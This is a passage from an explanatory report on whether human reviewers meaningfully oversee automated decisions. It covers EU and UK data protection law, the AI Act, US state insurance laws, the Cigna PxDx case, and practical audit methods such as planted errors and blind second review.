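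An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having someone sign each output. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates people's probability of repaying a loan and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA for her data. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It also said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

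The court held that the score could itself be the decision. It reasoned that the term "decision" is broad enough to cover a calculated probability, and that SCHUFA produced this one automatically. The score also affected people significantly, since banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was low, according to the German court. If the score did not count as a decision, the court said, there would be a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the score and the bank could not explain it without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it.

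The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which means that an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

Giving a human reviewer the final say may not be enough to avoid Article 22. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the article still applied in this judgment even though people at the banks may have been involved, because they followed the scores almost every time. On that reading, the insurer's recommendation counts as the decision even if a clinician signs it. The insurer would be breaking the law unless it had its patients' explicit consent or a suitable basis in law. This extends the judgment somewhat, since SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, while the insurer has both the software and the clinician in-house. But it would be odd if an insurer could avoid the rule by both producing the recommendation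 and acting on it.

As with the Durham police, though, frequent agreement does not prove deference. If 95% of the software's recommendations are right, a careful clinician will also follow them "in almost all cases". The court did not have to tell careful reviewers from careless ones, because it relied on the German court's account of how banks used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggested a better test in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. Unlike the clinician who signs 500 refusals a day, the careful clinician would have notes to show this.

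### The UK's relaxation

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Most of the Act's remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026).

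Under the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". A car insurer that lets software refuse claims no longer has to fit one of the three exceptions, but it must tell customers about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction largely survives for health data, which can be used in a solely automated decision only with explicit consent, or with a substantial public interest combined with either a contract or a law.

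The ICO's draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), explains what makes involvement meaningful. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when doing so can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

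These criteria apply to each decision about a person. The ICO says that spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. An institution that sends only doubtful cases to an expert is therefore making solely automated decisions about the others, even if this approach produces the fewest errors. This can still be lawful, but the institution has to provide the safeguards.

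The clinician probably meets the criteria on authority and qualifications but can hardly meet the first and last criteria in 58 seconds, so the refusals would count as solely automated. Because they use medical records, the insurer would need to satisfy the health-data restriction as well as offer the safeguards. The relaxation therefore helps the insurer very little.

The ICO has found the same pattern in recruitment. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested that humans were often not meaningfully involved. Human involvement can also vary within one hiring process. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager considers the successful candidate's responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low score.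 An employer could therefore show an inspector many careful reviews even if it rejected most applicants without one.

The latest available version of the guidance was not final. The consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO plans to use the guidance to develop a statutory code of practice, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The government can also decide by regulation that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but those changes were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* was published.

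### Designing systems that people can oversee

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build certain AI systems and how institutions staff them. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as deciding who gets public benefits, and systems that are part of regulated products, such as some medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. The Commission's *Article 26* separately requires institutions that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

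Neither article generally requires a person to check each output before it takes effect. The clearest exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law may waive this for police and border control.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since planted errors misled even trained physicians in the ChatGPT trial. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also examine how responsibility is divided unevenly between suppliers and users. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the insurer decides whether to give one clinician 500 cases.

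It is also hard to tell whether an institution has complied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective human oversight. An inspector can check in a minute or two that an override button works, but finding out whether the clinician would press it when the software is wrong takes something like the planted-error tests described earlier.

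These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes. For regulated products, it postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*).

Even then, they may never apply to the insurer. The Act lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance as high-risk, but examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* put the handling of health-insurance claims outside that category. The Commission reasons that checking whether a claim is valid under a policy is different from assessing risk or setting a price, even if the result affects what the patient gets. The Commission published its guidelines as a draft on 19 May 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *A Look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act Guidelines*, so this could change.

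Similar software would be classed as high-risk if a public authority used it to decide who is entitled to healthcare. A welfare office's software would also be high-risk even if it only flagged applications for an official to investigate, because a flag can lead to delay or refusal. It is hard to see why patients need more protection from a public body's software than from a private insurer's when both organisations can refuse the same operation.

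If the Act did cover the insurer, its software could satisfy Article 14 with clear explanations and a working override. Article 26 would be harder to satisfy. The clinician may have the competence, training and authority it requires, but 58 seconds a case is surely not "the necessary support". The article sets no minimum time, so a regulator or court would have to reach that conclusion.

The draft examples also show that human review can take a system out of the high-risk category. Software that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on health benefits is exempt, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports. If officials start reading only the summaries, that reason for the exemption no longer applies, but the supplier may not find out.

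### Rules that name the person who decides

Two American state laws deal more directly with the insurer's situation. They concern refusals based on medical necessity, meaning the insurer believes the patient does not need the treatment.

California's SB 1120 allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, to decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software may not refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers can still use software to help with reviews, but it may not base its determination solely on a group dataset.

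That last condition is weaker than it sounds. Any model that predicts one patient's needs is trained on other patients' data, and almost any such model also uses some facts about that one patient. An insurer could therefore meet the condition with a model that uses only the patient's age and diagnosis. The requirement that a professional consider the patient's circumstances is more demanding.

Arizona's HB 2175 requires an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually before it takes effect. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. The rule covers recommendations from nurses as well as computers, which makes sense because physicians in Gaube's experiment did about equally badly with wrong advice whether it came from a person or a computer.

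The clinician's 500 signatures would break both laws, because nobody can consider a medical history and the treating doctor's reasons in 58 seconds, 500 times a day, and few clinicians are competent in every specialty that so many requests would involve. In Arizona, the clinician would also need to be a medical director. But neither law sets a minimum time or a maximum caseload, so to prove a breach, regulators would need the insurer's records of how long each file was open. The same difficulty affects WISeR, the Medicare pilot in which a licensed clinician must confirm each refusal.

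In September 2026, California extended the idea of human decision-making to employment, with a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. The law would not help the insurer's patients because it covers employment. As under Article 22, a rule against AI-only decisions must also settle how much a manager has to do before a decision counts as human.

### Rules about checkable reasoning

The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support describes when software that advises clinicians is not a medical device under US law, and so does not need the agency's authorisation. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption, however clear its explanations are.

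A program that recommends a drug might show the guideline it used, the patient's relevant test results and any missing information. A clinician could then follow the reasoning and reject the recommendation. If the program gave only a score from a secret formula, the clinician would have little to check. The FDA also recognises that a clinician may not have time to review the reasoning when a patient needs urgent treatment.

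This guidance probably does not apply to the insurer, whose software judges coverage instead of advising on treatment. If it did apply, the insurer might well meet the condition, which concerns what the software is designed to let a clinician do. A clear explanation could satisfy it even if the clinician signed every refusal without reading the explanation. A clinician who did read the explanations could still be misled, as CORA's citations seem to have misled some physicians.

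In Arizona, human review is an extra safeguard on the insurer's decision, while under the FDA's guidance the possibility of review is part of the reason the agency does not examine the software beforehand. If clinicians do not check the software's reasoning, it is possible that nobody has tested whether it is right.

### Do these rules make weak systems look acceptable?

In 2022 Ben Green published an analysis of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms.

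If a welfare office wants to buy software that wrongly accuses one honest applicant in ten, an oversight rule lets it say that an official makes the final decision instead of having to defend that error rate. When errors come to light, the supplier can blame the official, and the official can say that they trusted the software. The promise of human oversight can also help justify using software in court, as in *Loomis*, where the judges allowed COMPAS at sentencing partly on the condition that a judge would weigh other factors too.

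Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and present evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public could then review the plan before it is approved.

The experiments on reviewers largely support Green's first point, though the child protection teams in Colorado seem to be an exception. His second point is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected if they could not promise human oversight. Robodebt and MiDAS show that officials were willing to adopt very bad systems with hardly any review.

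One reply to Green is that human review has purposes other than accuracy. The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted to see her data and have entries she believed were wrong erased. A patient whose insurer refuses to cover an operation needs reasons, a chance to supply missing facts and someone with the power to change the decision. Naming a licensed professional also gives a regulator or court someone to question. These purposes matter even if the professional makes as many mistakes as the software, because a patient can challenge a mistake only if someone is responsible for it.

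This argument supports a right to contest decisions, but it does little to justify routine signatures. A clinician who signs 500 refusals a day has no reasons to give beyond those the software produced. The insurer chose the software and the staffing, so holding the clinician responsible also blames someone who may have had no say in the workload.

A nominal review can weaken the right to contest a decision, because the UK's safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If the insurer persuades a regulator that its clinician's review is meaningful, patients lose the guarantees of information and human intervention. It would be better to give people those guarantees whenever software has strongly influenced a significant decision, even if a person signed it.

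Contesting decisions cannot replace checking them, either. If 5% of the insurer's refusals are wrong, it wrongly refuses 25 patients a day. If one in five of them appeals and every appeal succeeds, the other 20 still go without treatment they should have had. Green's burden of proof would help those 20, because the insurer would have to show beforehand how many wrong refusals its clinician catches. None of the laws above expressly requires that evidence.

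## What must an institution provide for review to work?

Suppose a protocol makes 2,000 recommendations a day, and an institution has four reviewers with seven working hours each:

4 × 7 × 3,600 / 2,000 ≈ 50 seconds per case

If a careful review takes five minutes, the institution needs 24 reviewers to examine all 2,000 daily cases. Its four reviewers could examine only 336 a day, or about one in six. To keep reviews careful, it has to hire more reviewers or choose which cases they review.

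### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused claims. Software called PxDx checked each test or treatment against a list of the conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor for refusal. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Company documents recorded more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total.

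Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It denied that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It added that the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but that the list only picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse. Processing a refusal individually could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had previously just paid for cheap tests.

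Muney's argument may justify the list but not the signatures, because a doctor's signature adds nothing if the list is right, and a doctor can't discover in 1.2 seconds that it is wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside doctor who read his medical record overturned the refusal seven months after the test. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would never be reviewed again.

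Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In spring 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims and let the case proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News notes that a judge at this stage considers only whether a claim is plausible, not its merits. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke federal benefits law. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of 30 November 2027. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. No court has yet decided whether such quick refusals were lawful, and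 nobody outside the company seems to know how many were wrong.

### Four conditions for a real review

More time would not have been enough for Cigna's doctors without the patients' records. In a 2026 commentary, summarised in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and the practical ability to intervene. An institution can check whether its reviewers have each of these.

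The knowledge reviewers need includes how often the protocol is currently right and which facts it leaves out. A simple check is to ask reviewers what share of flags are correct and compare their answers with the measured figure. For the screening protocol, the right answer would be 27%, not 90%. Participants in the heart-sound experiment did not know how often the system was right once it began to deteriorate. Reviewers also need the facts of the case. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims they received lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

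To check review time, the institution can record how long each file stays open and compare that with how long a careful review takes. It should look at the whole distribution, because if reviewers spend 10 seconds on nine cases in ten and almost seven minutes on the tenth, the average is about 50 seconds. That split might be sensible if the quick cases are simple. Cigna tracked its doctors' speed, but it set targets for finishing quickly. A later ProPublica article, reposted by PNHP, an American group that campaigns for national health insurance, describes a four-minute target for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not do a good job that fast.

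A reviewer with formal authority to override a protocol can still have good reasons not to. In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which an AI tool flags a thyroid lump as probable cancer but the doctor judges it to be a harmless cyst. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. To reject it, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient, and risk a lawsuit if the tool was right. Paperwork alone can strongly deter overrides. Each of the four reviewers has 500 cases and 420 minutes a day. If an override takes five minutes, 25 overrides take 125 minutes and leave about 37 seconds for each of the other 475 cases. The institution should therefore compare how long overrides and approvals take, and count how many overrides managers reverse.

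Reviewers also need to be able to stop a decision before it does harm. The institution can test this by having a reviewer reject an invented case and timing how long the letter, payment or drug order takes to stop. Under Robodebt, tribunal members could cancel one person's debt but could not stop the averaging that had produced it. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, recommend giving reviewers a way to escalate problems with the system as well as with a single output. They also point out that the same time and information may be enough for one checking task and too little for another, so an institution has to assess each task separately.

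These conditions are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested whether meeting all four makes reviewers catch more errors. They are not sufficient. The physicians in the ChatGPT trial had training, had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and were free to ignore the suggestions, yet the planted errors still misled them. An institution that meets all four conditions still has to measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

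### Keeping a record of each review

That measurement starts with a log of what the reviewer saw and did. The log should include the protocol's output and version, any explanation or warning on the screen, which parts of the file the reviewer opened and for how long, and the final decision. If it records only the decision, an auditor can't tell a reviewer who ignored a crucial test result from one whose screen never showed it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions also specify beforehand who reviews, at what point, with what information and authority, and how they document the review.

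Records can also determine the outcome of legal disputes. In the Cigna case, a company medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal generates its own letter, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter on file. The plaintiffs had no contrary evidence, so the judge accepted that PxDx had not processed those three plaintiffs' claims and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on it (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Patients can rarely produce such records themselves, but an institution that fails to keep them also takes a risk. Berz (2026) argues in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that courts may draw conclusions against a party that did not preserve or disclose information under its control.

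Reviewers should also record why they override the protocol. Choosing from a short list of reasons, such as "wrong input data" or "relevant fact missing from the protocol", takes seconds and makes the reasons easy to count. If reviewers cite the same missing fact in 40 overrides in a month, the institution should probably change the protocol. It should also ask reviewers to explain a random sample of approvals. Otherwise approving is always less work than overriding, which gives reviewers under time pressure a reason to approve.

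### What a low override rate means

Suppose two offices each review 10,000 outputs and override only 100, one because its protocol is good and the other because its reviewers approve almost anything.

Blind second review can distinguish them. Each office takes a random sample of 500 approved cases and gives them to another expert, who sees the full file but neither the protocol's output nor the first reviewer's decision. A third expert settles any disagreement without knowing which answer was whose. The results might look like this:

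| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Approved outputs | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Errors found in 500 approved outputs | 3 | 50 |
| Estimated errors among all approved outputs | 59 | 990 |
| Highest possible share of errors that reviewers caught | 63% | 9% |

The last row is based on the assumption that all 100 overrides were correct. In that case, Office B's reviewers caught 100 errors and approved about 990 others. If some overrides were mistakes, the reviewers caught fewer than 100 errors, so the office should re-review a sample of overrides too.

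Office B clearly has a problem. Office A has a good protocol, but the sample doesn't show whether its reviewers are attentive. Three errors in 500 is consistent with about 12 to 170 errors among all the approved outputs, so the reviewers may have caught as many as 89% of the errors or as few as 37%. Settling this would require a larger, more expensive sample because a good protocol makes so few mistakes.

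Planted errors are more efficient here. If each of the four reviewers gets one a day, together they will see 80 in a month of 20 working days. If they catch 72 of the 80, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is 81% to 95%.

Reviewers who pass such a test before launch may fail it a year later. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When those systems later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. The institution should therefore keep planting cases for as long as it uses the protocol.

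### Subgroups, early warnings and suspension

An institution also needs to break down its results by subgroup and sample small groups separately, as in the tests before launch. Some subgroups should be defined by data source, such as patients whose records came from another hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* also recommends tracking calibration, missing values and override rates after launch.

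Some of these figures are available long before anyone knows the right answers. *Validation is not enough* notes that a hospital typically waits days to weeks to confirm which patients had sepsis. Meanwhile, it can track how often the model raises alerts, how much data is missing, and how quickly staff respond. If the share of patients with an alert jumps from 18% to 30% overnight, something has changed, but it could be the patients, the software, or a laboratory that has stopped sending results.

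Someone then has to decide whether to keep using the protocol. The institution should name that person in advance, preferably someone whose budget doesn't depend on the protocol's savings, and set a threshold for suspension. Suppose it will accept errors in 1% of approved outputs and suspends the protocol if a sample of 500 contains ten or more errors. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample will trigger a suspension by chance about 3% of the time. If the true rate has risen to 3%, a sample will trigger a suspension about 93% of the time.

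Suspending the protocol also requires a fallback. At five minutes a case, the four reviewers can decide 336 of the day's 2,000 cases without the protocol, so the backlog grows by 1,664 a day. A manager facing that backlog will be very reluctant to suspend the protocol. An insurer could pay small claims without review while the protocol is off, as Cigna did before it created its list. A hospital could return to its previous criteria if staff still know how to use them. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* treats the ability to work safely without the system as part of meaningful oversight.

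### How often do these controls exist?

There is little published evidence of institutional controls for continuing expert oversight. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch.

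The finding doesn't fully support Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes" once the software goes live. Researchers who write about building a model may have no reason to describe what the hospital did a year later. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 deployments were randomly selected and fully reported, finding no mechanism in any of them would be compatible with about one in five deployments overall having one.

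Guidance has the same gap, which makes the finding more believable. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing and evaluating decision-support systems that learn from data. Twenty-three made recommendations about involving health professionals, but none suggested involving them in monitoring after launch. Institutions also have little research on how to monitor a system. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific methods as sparse and heterogeneous.

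### Who should answer for a mistake?

If nobody monitors the system, the clinician who approved a harmful output is the easiest person to blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, and assumes that doctors who are already short of time can reliably detect the errors of complex systems. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that current governance makes individuals responsible while hiding the part institutions play. They want the organisations that design and deploy these tools to bear more of the liability, and communities to have the power to suspend harmful ones. The law professor W. Nicholson Price II also thinks that oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

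Researchers have called people in this position "liability sinks" or "moral crumple zones", the latter after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Atiku and colleagues use these terms for cases where blame falls on someone who had little control over the system. The four reviewers with 50 seconds per case fit this description.

Others argue that the professional should remain accountable. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that a clinician's accountability cannot pass to a tool that is incapable of ethical judgment. That seems right, but the hospital or the developer could still be held responsible, since people run both. Berz argues that a system that is better than doctors on average can still systematically harm a minority of patients, so a doctor should not escape responsibility simply by following it. Berz would keep the clinician as the legally accountable decision-maker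 and require institutions to validate the systems they provide.

A doctor who can never be blamed has less reason to read the file carefully. But liability encourages careful reading only if the doctor has time, and it can also distort decisions. Suppose patients are best off if doctors biopsy thyroid lumps with at least a 10% chance of cancer. If a missed cancer is 100 times as bad for the doctor as a needless biopsy, the doctor is safest ordering a biopsy whenever the chance is above about 1%. That doctor will accept many false alarms that a good reviewer should reject.

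The strongest proposals divide responsibility according to what each party can control. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out that a doctor performing an endoscopy cannot inspect the AI's training data or change its updates. It would make developers responsible for defining the intended use, documenting limitations and validating updates. Healthcare organisations would be responsible for local testing, training, monitoring and responding to incidents, and clinicians for interpreting the output in light of the patient's circumstances. On this approach, a doctor who had ten minutes and ignored a test result that plainly contradicted the output should bear much of the blame, but most of it should fall on the hospital if the doctor had 50 seconds and the result was on another screen.

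A court could tell these cases apart only if the log recorded what the doctor saw and for how long. Chan (2026), in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, argues that the best liability rule depends on the record available. Depending on the conditions, the best rule may be strict liability, where a party pays for harm even if it was not careless; comparative fault, which divides the cost by share of blame; or a safe harbour, which protects those who met a set standard. Chan also warns that developers can design the record on which their future liability depends. For example, a developer could have the software log every click on "approve" as an independent clinical review, which would make the doctor look responsible for an output they had barely seen.

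A safe harbour could give hospitals a good reason to adopt the controls described above, but its effect depends heavily on what they must show to qualify. A hospital that only has to show that a clinician signed every output has no reason to hire more than the four reviewers. If it must instead show that its reviewers catch, say, 90% of planted errors, it will have to give them enough time to do so.
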